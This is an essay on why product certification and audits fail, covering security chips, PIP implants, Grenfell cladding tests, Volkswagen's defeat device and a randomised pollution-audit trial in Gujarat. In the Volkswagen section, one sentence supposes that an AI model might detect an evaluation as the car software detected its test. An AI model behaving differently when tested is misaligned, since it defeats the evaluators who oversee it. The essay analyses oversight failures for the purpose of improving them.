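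Murdoch and colleagues argue that vendors naturally prefer a lab that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner, and labs with high standards complained to them about losing business. National bodies can revoke a lab's licence, but Murdoch and colleagues knew of no case in which one had. Drimer and colleagues suggested that agencies may hold back for fear of undermining confidence in the scheme or driving evaluation work abroad.

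An evaluation can also exclude the part of a product that matters most to its users. Banks used IBM's 4758 security module to guard their cryptographic keys, and it held the highest FIPS 140 level. Its evaluation covered the hardware and core software but not IBM's program for managing the keys, which was supposed to prevent any one person from obtaining the most sensitive ones. In 2001 a researcher found a flaw that let one person obtain them without breaking into the certified hardware.

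Secrecy makes these limits harder to discover. British banks asked courts to accept certification as evidence against customers who disputed withdrawals, but often withheld the reports. Without them, neither the court nor the customer's expert could see what the lab had left out.

Those customers, whom banks accused of carelessness or fraud, often bore the losses when a lab wrongly passed a product. The vendor, the lab and the certification body had much less to lose. Drimer and colleagues proposed that certification bodies pay outsiders $10,000 for each vulnerability they found in a product certified at EAL3, and $100,000 at EAL4, so that a careless lab would cost its own regulator money.

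This diagnosis fits the PIN terminals closely but explains less about the Infineon chips. There is no evidence that Infineon chose lenient labs, the EUCLEAK evaluations covered the faulty code, and enough of the paperwork was public for Roche to count the certificates. A government-run lab using the same methods might well have missed the same flaws. Better incentives could have led the labs to try more unusual tests, but the labs still would not have known which ones to try.

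### What certification achieved

Certified products also resisted many attacks. The 4758's hardware had several layers of tamper detection, and both PIN terminals protected the banks' keys much better than they protected customers' data. Certification probably contributed to these defences, though vendors selling to banks might have built them anyway.

As with the voting machines, the reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many flaws the labs caught and vendors fixed before certification. They therefore can't calculate a failure rate from the published failures.

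Comparing known flaws in certified and uncertified products would help only if researchers had searched both equally hard. They have good reason to concentrate on certified chips, which guard valuable secrets, and this would make certification look worse than it is. But a vendor that pays for a demanding evaluation may also design more carefully, which would make certification look better. The Cambridge study at least chose its two terminals for their popularity, and both failed, but two is a tiny sample of the more than 200 types that vendors had offered in Europe. Drimer and colleagues say theirs was the first open evaluation of any of them.

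A certificate can also become outdated as attacks improve. In 2012 Murdoch and colleagues observed that by the time a PIN terminal's certification expired, the product was probably no longer sold. They suggested that advances in criminals' abilities should also trigger a new evaluation.

The European Union has since moved partly in this direction. In February 2025 its EUCC scheme began to replace the national Common Criteria schemes. EUCC limits most certificates to five years and requires their holders to monitor and deal with vulnerabilities found after certification. It keeps the Common Criteria method and the independent labs. The sec-certs database lists a 2025 certificate, at EAL6 with additions, for an Infineon chip line that also appears in Roche's count. The lab's full report is still confidential.

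## PIP breast implants: a certifier that announced its visits and did not test the product

The labs that passed the Infineon chips had examined them, but TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, approved silicone breast implants for more than 12 years without taking one off the production line to analyse its contents. For much of that time the French manufacturer, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), was filling many of them with a gel it had never declared. TÜV Rheinland had broad rights to inspect the factory, so the case is mainly about a certifier not using the access it had.

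### What TÜV Rheinland had to check

In the European Union, private companies called notified bodies decide whether riskier medical devices may carry the CE mark, which lets manufacturers sell them across the EU. Member states choose these companies and notify the European Commission of their choices. The EU's AI Act also uses notified bodies.

*Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2017) sets out the rules that applied to PIP under a 1993 directive. A manufacturer could apply to the notified body of its choice. It then had to let that body carry out all necessary inspections and give it all relevant information.

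PIP used a procedure called full quality assurance, in which the notified body audits the manufacturer's system for designing, making and inspecting its products. The theory is that a factory with sound procedures will make sound products. TÜV Rheinland had to visit the factory before approving the system and make periodic inspections afterwards. It also had to presume that a system following the relevant European standards was adequate.

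In 2003 the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, so TÜV Rheinland also had to examine a design file. PIP submitted the file on 25 February 2004 and received its certificate 19 days later, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. Neither the audit nor the file review required anyone to open an implant. If the factory used a different material from the one in the file, the certifier could find out only from records, storerooms or staff, or by choosing to test the product.

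### From approved gel to industrial silicone

TÜV Rheinland first approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed its approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007. The design file named a gel from the supplier Nusil, but criminal investigators later established that PIP had started using another gel in October 2002, the month of the first renewal. According to W Radio's *Justicia de Francia ordena indemnizar a 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos* (2026), the substitute was a cheap industrial silicone that was not approved for medical use and made the implants more likely to rupture.

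TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) gives the certifier's account of how PIP hid its use of undeclared gel from auditors. PIP always said that it used only the declared gel. It supplied matching design files, batch files and manufacturing instructions, and systematically concealed anything that pointed to another material. The certifier announced its visits, so PIP also had time to prepare for them.

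The French medical regulator, then called AFSSAPS, inspected PIP on 16 and 17 March 2010 and found that many implants contained a gel other than Nusil's. PIP went into liquidation within two weeks. The French health ministry and several foreign authorities advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution, because they could rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation.

Estimates of how many women received PIP implants vary. W Radio reports that PIP sold nearly half a million defective implants between 2001 and 2010 and exported 84% of its production. FDAnews' *French court overturns ruling in implant suit* puts the number of women at more than 400,000, in 68 countries. The two figures can't both be right if most women received a pair, since half a million implants would be enough for only about 250,000 women. Some of these women probably had the approved gel, because the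 sales figures start before PIP switched from it.

### Powers the certifier did not use

The table compares the certifier's powers and duties under the directive with what judges later found it had done.

| Check | Status under the directive | What TÜV Rheinland did at PIP |
|---|---|---|
| Factory visits | Required | Eight between 1998 and 2008 |
| Review of the design file | Required after the 2003 change | Issued certificates in 2004 and 2009 |
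| Unannounced visits | Allowed | None; it announced all eight visits |
| Tests during unannounced visits | Allowed | None |
| Visits to suppliers | Required only with a specific reason | Did not visit Nusil |
| Purchase records | Could demand them where justified | Courts differ: never inspected (Germany), checked from 2004 (France) |

The disagreement over purchase records mattered a great deal in court. German judges worked on the basis that TÜV Rheinland had never inspected PIP's business records. French judges relied on the criminal investigation, in which the auditors said checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in a surveillance audit. The French account makes the certifier look more diligent, but it also means the auditors had seen the evidence.

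### Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court held that the certifier's work was not meant to protect patients, and that regular, announced visits were enough when nobody suspected anything. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU court what the directive required.

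The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2017 that a notified body had no general obligation to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect business records. But once it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out whether the certificate should stand. The judges reasoned that the duty to withdraw bad certificates would be "a dead letter" if a certifier could ignore such evidence.

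The court disagreed with the German appeal court about the purpose of certification. Its press release, *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), says that notified bodies take part to protect the people who use the devices. Under the ruling, national law determines when a patient can claim damages from a notified body.

The ruling gives a certifier a reason to act on warning signs but little reason to look for them. A certifier that reads only what the manufacturer shows it, on a date the manufacturer knows in advance, will see fewer signs and so have fewer duties. In PIP's case, though, some of the signs were in material the auditors had already examined.

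### Whether the fraud was undetectable

PIP hid the industrial gel, but the purchasing records that the auditors said they had checked showed how little approved gel it was buying. Its purchases from Nusil fell sharply from 2002. In 2004 it bought none and still made about 20,000 implants.

TÜV Rheinland has maintained that nobody could have detected the fraud (Medical Xpress, *German certifier in breast implant scandal set for retrial*, 2018). It told the Cour de cassation that comparing purchases with production was harder than it sounded, because auditors would have had to pick out orders for one gel among PIP's many raw materials, separate one type of implant from the rest of its output, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. International audit standards called for sampling rather than a full reconciliation.

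This argument has some force for a year in which PIP bought too little gel, but it is much weaker for 2004, when PIP bought none. Old stock might have explained the gap, but an auditor could have asked to see it. The auditors could also have noticed that the factory was making implants but not buying their main ingredient, even if they never found the industrial gel or suspected fraud.

The company's point about complaints is stronger. It said PIP's cumulative rupture rate from 2002 to 2007 was around 0.04%, in line with other manufacturers, and that an increase appeared only at the end of 2009. British women had made about 20 isolated complaints, though some claimants alleged hundreds. Under the rules, the authorities did not send incident reports to notified bodies. If this is right, patients' complaints gave TÜV Rheinland little warning, and the regulator had better grounds for suspicion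 in March 2010 than the certifier had for most of the period.

But the auditors had seen other problems at the factory. In a second ruling, *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), the Cour de cassation pointed to large and recurring departures from the approved procedures for sterilisation, incident monitoring and complaints. The auditors, who worked for TÜV Rheinland's French sister company, recorded these departures but played down their importance and recommended that PIP keep its certificate. They also grew steadily closer to PIP, and more access would not have corrected their leniency.

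TÜV Rheinland also points out that the criminal courts recognised it as a victim of PIP's fraud, and Citeline's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings* confirms that this finding is final. The finding shows that PIP lied to its certifier, which nobody seriously disputes. But the civil courts had to decide only whether TÜV Rheinland had been careless, and a certifier can be careless even when it has been deceived. CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision* warns notified bodies that a manufacturer's fraud may not protect them if a thorough inspection could have uncovered it.

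Judges had the advantage of hindsight, and police investigators had already compared PIP's purchases with its output for them. Even so, overlooking the zero purchases in 2004 is difficult to excuse. The fraud was hard to prove from the paperwork, but an attentive auditor would have had reason to ask for an explanation that PIP could not easily give.

### Thirteen years of French judgments

French courts reversed course more than once on whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. In 2013 the commercial court in Toulon found the company liable to about 1,700 women and six distributors, and ordered it to pay each woman about $3,300. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence overturned the decision in July 2015, leaving hundreds of women to repay the money, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). The company argued at the time that its job was to inspect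 the manufacturing process, not the implants.

After *Schmitt*, the Cour de cassation ordered a retrial in October 2018. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court* (2019) explains that because TÜV Rheinland had said its auditors checked the raw-material records, it should have investigated further. In February 2021 the Aix court found TÜV Rheinland liable and awarded €3,000 to each claimant. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that the case involved more than 13,000 women. Three months later, however, the Paris appeal court dismissed the claims of women who had received their implants before September 2006, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021).

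In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding on the main issue, that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, but objected to the dates from which the two appeal courts had held it responsible. The Aix court had blamed it for CE marks going back to April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the same court thought that auditors should have spotted the discrepancy at their visit of 24–26 November 2004. The Paris court had chosen September 2006, although the purchasing figures had justified a surprise visit well before then. TÜV Rheinland emphasised that the judges had overturned part or all of the appeal rulings and sent the case to Lyon.

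The Cour de cassation reached the same conclusion in two 2024 rulings. According to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac's summary in *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (2025), the court held that the certifier could be liable because it should have made inspections, unannounced or prompted by the circumstances, that might have revealed the defect.

Women had received only provisional payments before 29 January 2026, when the Toulon court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay final compensation of €6,000 to €47,000 each to 371 women, 341 of them British. Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos* quotes the women's lawyer, who expects a series of such decisions over the next two years. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, had received a four-year prison sentence for fraud.

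These awards could make careless certification expensive, a risk the voting-machine and chip labs rarely faced. But the first final payments came almost 16 years after the regulator's inspection. The incentive also differs by country. According to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, German courts had rejected every PIP claim against the certifier by the time Schmitt's case reached the Federal Court of Justice.

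### Unannounced visits as a remedy

Surprise visits would have made PIP's concealment much harder, because PIP would have had to hide the industrial gel every working day instead of preparing for a known date. The French courts accepted that such visits would have uncovered the fraud, though nobody can test that claim now.

An auditor who arrives unannounced but reads only the batch files still sees only what the manufacturer wrote. To reveal more, a visit to PIP would have had to include the storeroom, the production line or a test of the gel. The certifier could also have bought implants from a distributor and analysed them without visiting PIP. It never tested an implant, so PIP never had to prepare a special one for it.

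Less than two months after *Schmitt*, the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), which replaced the old directive. The current rules require notified bodies to make unannounced checks on production even without any particular suspicion, a stronger duty than the one the court had found in the directive.

The European Commission now wants to relax the rule on unannounced checks. In July 2026 notified bodies warned in an open letter that the Commission's proposals would largely abolish such checks at production sites. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, a press release from the German association of TÜV companies, predicts that inspectors would often discover defects only after someone became suspicious or a patient was harmed. The association has an interest in the outcome, and the release also warns that the changes would endanger notified bodies' finances. Data on how often unannounced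 visits find problems that announced visits miss would be more persuasive than the association's warnings.

Supporters of the reform argue that the present system also harms patients by keeping devices from them. In October 2024 the European Parliament blamed shortages of medical devices on problems in applying the rules. Its health committee backed a version of the reform on 3 December 2026, by 28 votes to 3 with 6 abstentions, and expected a full vote later that month, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. Under the committee's text, some product updates would no longer trigger a complete reassessment, and notified bodies would rely more on earlier audits, including those from other countries. The same day, the TÜV-Verband criticised the vote for reducing independent checks.

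Relying on earlier audits would save time, but it would also carry their mistakes forward. TÜV Rheinland renewed PIP's approval in 2007, after its auditors had overlooked the gap in the purchasing records at their November 2004 visit. Risk-based inspection also works only if the inspector learns about the risk. RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reports that the notified bodies' trade group has asked for access to Eudamed, the EU's medical-device database, so that its members can carry out the reform's risk-based oversight. That request looks reasonable given TÜV Rheinland's complaint that incident reports from PIP's patients went to others.

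## Grenfell cladding and Volkswagen diesels: products that passed in a form made for the test

TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's implants without testing any of them. Labs did test both the cladding materials later used on Grenfell Tower and the diesel cars that Volkswagen sold as clean. But the makers had arranged for the labs to test either a different product from the one people used or one that behaved differently during the test.

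| Product | What passed | What people used |
|---|---|---|
| Arconic cladding panel | A flat panel riveted to a frame | At Grenfell, a panel folded into a hanging tray |
| Kingspan K15 insulation | An older formula, behind cement-based boards | A newer formula, behind many kinds of panel |
| Celotex RS5000 insulation | Foam in a wall with extra fire-resistant boards near the sensors | At Grenfell, the same foam behind Arconic's panels |
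| Volkswagen diesel cars | A car running its full emission controls in a lab | A car that cut back those controls on the road |

The fire at Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, killed 72 people on 14 June 2017. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) traces how the panels and insulation came to market.

### How a wall passes a fire test

English building guidance offered two ways to insulate the outside of a building more than 18 metres tall. One was to use insulation of limited combustibility, which ruled out foams like those made by Kingspan and Celotex. The other was to show that the complete wall, including its panels, insulation and fire barriers, met set criteria in a large-scale test called BS 8414. BRE, a government research body until it was privatised in 1997, had developed the test, and for years it was the only British lab that could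 run it.

The standard, BSI's *Fire Performance of External Cladding* (2002), describes a test that exposes a full-scale wall to a controlled external fire. Timber burns in a chamber at the bottom to imitate flames breaking out through a window, while sensors higher up record temperatures. To pass, flames must not reach the top within 60 minutes, and the temperature rise at sensors five metres above the chamber must stay below 600°C for the first 15 minutes (Schulz et al., 2020). Falling debris and burning droplets don't count against the wall.

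The company paying for the test decided what went on the rig. A pass was valid only for that combination of parts, but manufacturers wanted to sell insulation to go behind whatever panels an architect chose. Schulz et al. also criticise "desktop studies", which used existing test data to approve walls that no lab had tested. *Development of a Fire Safety Assessment Test for External Cladding Systems*, which compiled a database of BS 8414 tests, found that some rigs were built with methods not used on real buildings.

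### Kingspan and Celotex design walls that pass

In May 2005 Kingspan tested its K15 foam behind cement-based boards that no builder would have installed as cladding. The wall passed. Kingspan meant the boards to represent any non-combustible panel, and it expected BRE to write a report extending the result to other walls. A Kingspan employee said that BRE had suggested this plan and then backed out after the test. BRE's witness denied this, but the Inquiry preferred the employee's account, which matched documents from the time.

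Kingspan advertised K15 as suitable for tall buildings anyway. By September 2006 it was also selling a different K15, with new chemistry and a perforated foil facing. The foil's supplier had warned that gases could escape through the holes and burn. Four walls containing the new foam were tested on the rig in 2007 and 2008, and all failed. A Kingspan employee called the first test a "raging inferno", and BRE ended it early because the lab might have caught fire. Kingspan kept citing the 2005 result and did not withdraw the report until October 2020.

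Kingspan's managers explained their inaction by saying that a failed wall test does not show which component was to blame. That is true, but the same reasoning undermines their marketing, which credited K15 with the 2005 pass.

Celotex wanted to compete with K15. In November 2013 Jonathan Roper, who worked on the project, wrote internally that "realistically our product shouldn't be used behind most cladding panels". In his slides, he estimated that a wall with aluminium composite panels, the type later used at Grenfell, had less than a 50% chance of passing, even with improved fire barriers. He put the chance at 80% for a wall with less combustible panels and 90% for one with cement boards.

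Celotex chose the less combustible panels, and the wall failed its first test in February 2014. BRE stopped the test after 26 minutes, when flames rose over the top of the rig. For a second attempt in May, Celotex replaced the 8 mm panels with 12 mm ones. It also placed 6 mm magnesium oxide boards, which do not burn, beside the upper temperature sensors and at the top of the rig. It covered these boards with 8 mm panels to keep the surface fairly even. The wall passed, and Celotex then sold the foam for tall buildings without mentioning the extra boards.

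Celotex's foam made up most of the insulation at Grenfell. Kingspan's K15 accounted for about 5%, and Kingspan did not know it was there until after the fire. According to Shares Magazine's *Kingspan claims vindication with latest Grenfell Inquiry report*, the company welcomed the inquiry's findings and again admitted "wholly unacceptable historical failings" in its British insulation business.

### The result Arconic withheld

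Arconic's panels contributed more to the disaster than the insulation did. Each had 3 mm of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily, between two thin sheets of aluminium. Installers could rivet the panels flat to a frame, but Grenfell had cassettes, which are panels that a fabricator has folded into trays to hang on hidden rails.

In December 2004 the French building institute CSTB tested the riveted and cassette forms of the panel for Arconic under the European standard. The riveted panel achieved Class B. CSTB stopped the cassette test after 850 seconds because the panel was giving off too much heat. Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry recap module two the cladding products* reports that the cassette burned ten times as quickly as the riveted panel and released seven times as much heat. Folding a panel into a cassette means cutting into its aluminium skin, which exposes more of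 the plastic, and the folded tray can trap the plastic as it melts.

Arconic's staff dismissed this as a rogue result without repeating the test, and kept telling customers that the panel was Class B in either form. Later tests showed that the result was genuine, and the Inquiry concluded that Arconic knew this by 2011 at the latest. Even the riveted panel's rating was doubtful. Claude Wehrle, an Arconic employee who dealt with certification, wrote in 2016 that the company had obtained it by "arranging" the system to pass.

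To sell the panel for British housing, Arconic needed a certificate from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), which certifies construction products. The BBA's contract required Arconic to disclose all its test data. When the BBA asked for fire data in 2007, Wehrle sent only the test result for the riveted panel and described it as "the fire reaction certificate for our product". The BBA issued its certificate in January 2008, and Arconic supplied a copy in 2014 to support the panel's use on Grenfell Tower.

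Wehrle later argued that the cassette test covered a single sample and was not a valid classification. That might have been a reason to explain the result to the BBA, but the contract did not allow withholding it. The Inquiry found that he had deliberately and dishonestly misled the BBA. Inside Housing's *Grenfell cladding manufacturer calls failure to release devastating fire tests* reports that Arconic called its failure to release the tests a "non-issue".

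### What the lab and the certifier could see

Philip Clark, who managed BRE's test hall, said he had not known about the extra boards in the Celotex test, but the Inquiry did not believe him. The panels covering the boards were red, unlike the rest of the wall, and he had signed for their delivery. The rig stood in BRE's hall for 17 days after the test. A camera on Clark's head recorded him saying that a flame seemed to have ceased "now that the board is there". His draft report included a photograph of the boards but did not mention them in the text.

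The Inquiry found no evidence that Clark had anything to gain. BRE had never trained him in independence or impartiality, and after the first test failed, he had discussed changes to the wall with Celotex. BRE expected staff to compare each rig with its drawings but did not train them to read architectural drawings. Over the years, BRE had also grown closer to its clients and more eager to help solve their problems.

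BRE said that the client decides what to test. This is reasonable, since a manufacturer may have good reasons to learn how an unusual design burns, but the report still has to describe the wall that burned. BRE had that wall in its own building and could inspect every part, so limited access does not explain what the report left out.

The BBA had less information, but it also overlooked some of what it had. The classification report for Arconic's panel gave Class B only to the riveted form. The BBA's project manager thought the fixing method was irrelevant because he was assessing the panel as it left the factory, an approach Arconic had encouraged while negotiating the certificate. That approach made little sense for assessing fire performance, because the panel had to be riveted or made into a cassette for the European test, and nobody would install it in any other form.

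The BBA was even less careful with K15. Its 2008 certificate stated that the foam had achieved Class 0, a British fire rating, although the BBA had no test data to support this. Kingspan had based the claim on tests of the foil facing alone, attached to a non-combustible board. The Inquiry accepted that both manufacturers had deceived the BBA, but thought that rigorous checks would have prevented it. It blamed the BBA's wish to keep its customers, and found the same fault in Local Authority Building Control, which issued misleading certificates for K15 and RS5000 and admitted that its approval scheme had failed in all respects, at least at first.

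### How the accreditor missed the failures

The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) had accredited the BBA as a certifier and BRE as a testing lab, under the two ISO/IEC standards for such bodies. UKAS depended mainly on fees from the organisations it accredited and rarely visited them unannounced.

UKAS's policy was to assess each type of certification, and watch each kind of test, at least once every four years. Between 2008 and 2016 it assessed the BBA's certification of walls and cladding only once, in 2009. The Inquiry found evidence that UKAS watched only one BS 8414 test in the same period, in 2016. UKAS noted weaknesses in BRE's internal audits from 2012 onwards, but treated them as separate problems and did not make BRE look for a common cause.

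More frequent visits might not have been enough, because UKAS looked mainly at whether the BBA had followed its general procedures. The contract for Arconic's panel described the fire assessment only in phrases such as "behaviour under fire", so an assessor could confirm that the BBA had completed the assessment without learning what it involved.

After the fire, UKAS assessors visited the BBA in July and August 2017 to examine its certificate for Arconic's panel. They reported that appropriate test data supported the certificate's statements, and did not notice that the fire data covered only the riveted form of the panel. The lead assessor had worked for the BBA until 2012, and the review covered years when he was still on its staff. His appointment broke no rule, because UKAS required a gap of only two years.

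UKAS also backed down when BRE complained. In May 2021, UKAS assessor John Leadbeater reported weaknesses in BRE's records and internal audits. After BRE objected, UKAS replaced his report with a milder one without consulting him, then withdrew that too. It left the criticisms for the next routine assessment, where Leadbeater again found numerous faults.

UKAS accepted that its systems needed improvement and told the Inquiry that it had changed several procedures. Its contracts now make clear that confidentiality does not bind it in cases of fraud or danger to people. But its only sanctions are suspending or withdrawing accreditation, and a certifier can choose to operate without accreditation.

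### Volkswagen's two modes

European carmakers needed type approval, the official permission to sell a model, from a national authority, and that approval was valid across the EU. A technical service, designated by the authority and paid by the manufacturer, ran or witnessed the tests. For the emissions test, the car ran on rollers in a lab, following a fixed, published schedule of speeds.

Volkswagen's software detected the emissions test from signals such as speed, engine running time and the position of the steering wheel, which the driver doesn't turn when the car is on rollers. An AI model might detect an evaluation in a similar way. The software ran the full emission controls in the lab and reduced them on the road, where the engine gave off far more nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of harmful air pollutants. The technical service could therefore have passed the car even if it did its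 job perfectly.

A study with a different purpose exposed the deception. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to know whether diesels sold in the United States stayed clean on the road. According to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers at West Virginia University, the aim was to show European lawmakers that low NOx emissions were feasible.

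The university's team drove three diesel cars on set routes in California with measuring equipment on board, as ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* describes. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on motorways between California and Washington State. California's air regulator tested two of the cars in its own lab. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) report that the project received about $69,000 in funding.

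On the road, one Volkswagen gave off 15 to 35 times as much NOx as the American standard allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times as much, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). CarAdvice's *How a university team revealed Volkswagen's emissions testing defeat device in 2014* reports that the third car, a BMW X5, averaged at or below the standard. The BMW's result made it harder to blame the Volkswagens' high readings on the measuring equipment or on diesel engines in general.

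American regulators later accused Volkswagen of installing illegal software in about half a million cars in the United States. The company put the worldwide figure at about 11 million.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) already re-tested cars after approval, but only a few dozen a year. Manufacturers also had to check cars that customers were driving. Neither programme detected a problem, probably because both relied largely on standard lab tests that the software could recognise. A re-test can catch a careless lab, but it has to differ from the original test to catch a product designed to pass that test.

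### From measurements to proof

The West Virginia results showed that the cars polluted too much but not why. The team submitted its final report in May 2014, and that December Volkswagen gave notice of a voluntary recall. Volkswagen's engineers did not admit to the software until 3 September 2015, after regulators had withheld approval for the company's 2016 diesel models. Without the road measurements, the regulators might never have asked for an admission, which the researchers had no power to force themselves.

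The manufacturers' own files contained the damaging results, so investigators at Grenfell needed legal powers to get them, not a new kind of measurement. Police obtained Arconic's documents in France through two European Investigation Orders, in 2017 and 2019. Arconic argued that a French law restricted what it could disclose to a foreign inquiry, and three of its current or former employees, including Wehrle, refused to testify. The BBA learned of the cassette test only in November 2018, from an expert's report to the Inquiry, and withdrew the certificate the following March. An Arconic witness accepted that the result would probably have stayed secret without the fire.

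An independent test in 2001 could have warned the industry about such panels. BRE ran the large-scale test for the government on aluminium panels with the same kind of plastic core. The Inquiry calls the results striking, but the government neither published them nor warned builders. The West Virginia team, by contrast, presented its findings at a public meeting in San Diego in spring 2014, with EPA staff in the audience.

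### Changes since

The Inquiry called for better fire-test methods and more openness about results, according to Global Insulation's *Final report on Grenfell Tower fire released*. It also wanted a new construction regulator to take over testing and certifying products. In February 2025 the government agreed to create a single regulator but declined to give it that role, arguing that a regulator that also certified products would have a conflict of interest.

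Publishing test results would help only if it included the failures. Arconic was willing to share a favourable result, but the BBA did not know about an unfavourable one. A rule requiring labs to report every test directly to a regulator would have been harder for Arconic to evade than its contractual duty to the BBA.

Europe had begun work on a more realistic car test before the scandal. A report by the ICCT (2014) covered 15 diesel cars and more than 140 hours of driving. Most of its vehicle data came from members of a European Commission working group that was preparing to add on-road tests to type approval. On-road tests with portable equipment became binding for new models in September 2017, although cars could at first emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory NOx limit.

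Since September 2020, Regulation (EU) 2018/858 has also required national authorities to check vehicles already on the market. It allows the Commission to test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle. Enforcement therefore depends less on the authority that first approved a model, which might be reluctant to expose its own mistake.

The problem extended well beyond Volkswagen. An ICCT study of 11 major markets (2017) found that diesel cars and other light diesel vehicles that had passed in the lab emitted 2.3 times the NOx limit on average in real use. Illegal software can explain only part of that gap, because a manufacturer can also legally tune an engine for a predictable test. The figures are for 2015, so they provide a baseline for the European reforms but don't show whether the reforms reduced emissions.

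## Changing who picks, pays and checks the auditor

Manufacturers chose and paid the testers in almost all of these cases, and critics often blamed that arrangement for lenient results. A scandal can't show how much the arrangement matters, because nobody knows what the same tester would have reported on different terms. In the Indian state of Gujarat, four economists persuaded the pollution regulator to change auditors' terms at about half of a group of factories, chosen at random. Independent engineers then repeated some of the auditors' measurements.

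### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court created the audit scheme in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each highly polluting plant in the study had to hire a private auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured air and water pollution. The auditor reported to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The rules looked strict. The board recertified audit teams every two years, and an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. A plant that filed no report risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

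But audits were suspiciously cheap. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the required samples. The board considered the reports unreliable and barely reviewed them.

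### The trial

The trial covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Auditors worked under new terms at 233 of the plants in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept hiring their own.

Under the new terms, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' plant readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places. These back-checks were unannounced and usually came within a couple of weeks of the audit.

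In the second year, the researchers also linked pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late that year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system. They did not warn the auditors or send the results to the board, so these visits showed how auditors behaved when they expected no check.

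Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59% exceeded it in the back-checks. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were just below the limit, at between 75% and 100% of the permitted level, compared with only 19% of the back-check readings. The auditors had apparently invented figures that would pass without attracting attention.

The table gives approximate results for all the air and water pollutants together, calculated from the researchers' estimates.

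| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

If auditors never reported a violation where the back-check found none, these figures imply that *d*, the share of flaws a tester catches, rose from about 35% under the old system to 86% under the new one. The remaining false reports mostly concerned water. For air pollution, the gap between audits and back-checks disappeared.

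In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and these firms reported more violations at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. Their leniency therefore depended heavily on the terms of the job, and the difference between the systems was not only a result of better auditors choosing the better-paid work. Most of these firms evidently knew how to measure pollution accurately and did so when it was in their financial interest.

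A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) The improvement was mainly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

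The size of the average reduction also depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. It falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the analysis caps the highest 1% of readings. Duflo and colleagues argue for leaving those readings uncapped because the plants had histories of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

Only the worst polluters responded, probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in less than 10% of cases where the excess was under 50%.

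### Which part of the package worked

The trial tested the changes as a single package, so its results don't show how much each one contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately.

The evidence about the individual changes is weaker. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just as accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. But auditors under the new terms had reported higher readings from the beginning of the trial, so the other changes probably helped too. Back-checks may also have worked on their own. After a recent back-check, a firm's reports on plants under the old system became more accurate, perhaps because the firm realised that the colleges might check those plants too.

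Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts reinforced each other. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some back-checks. Without back-checks, an assigned auditor could keep the higher fee and skip the sampling, or take a bribe. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of sampling, assigning the auditor would not ensure that the sampling was done. The argument is persuasive, but the trial did not test a version with one part missing.

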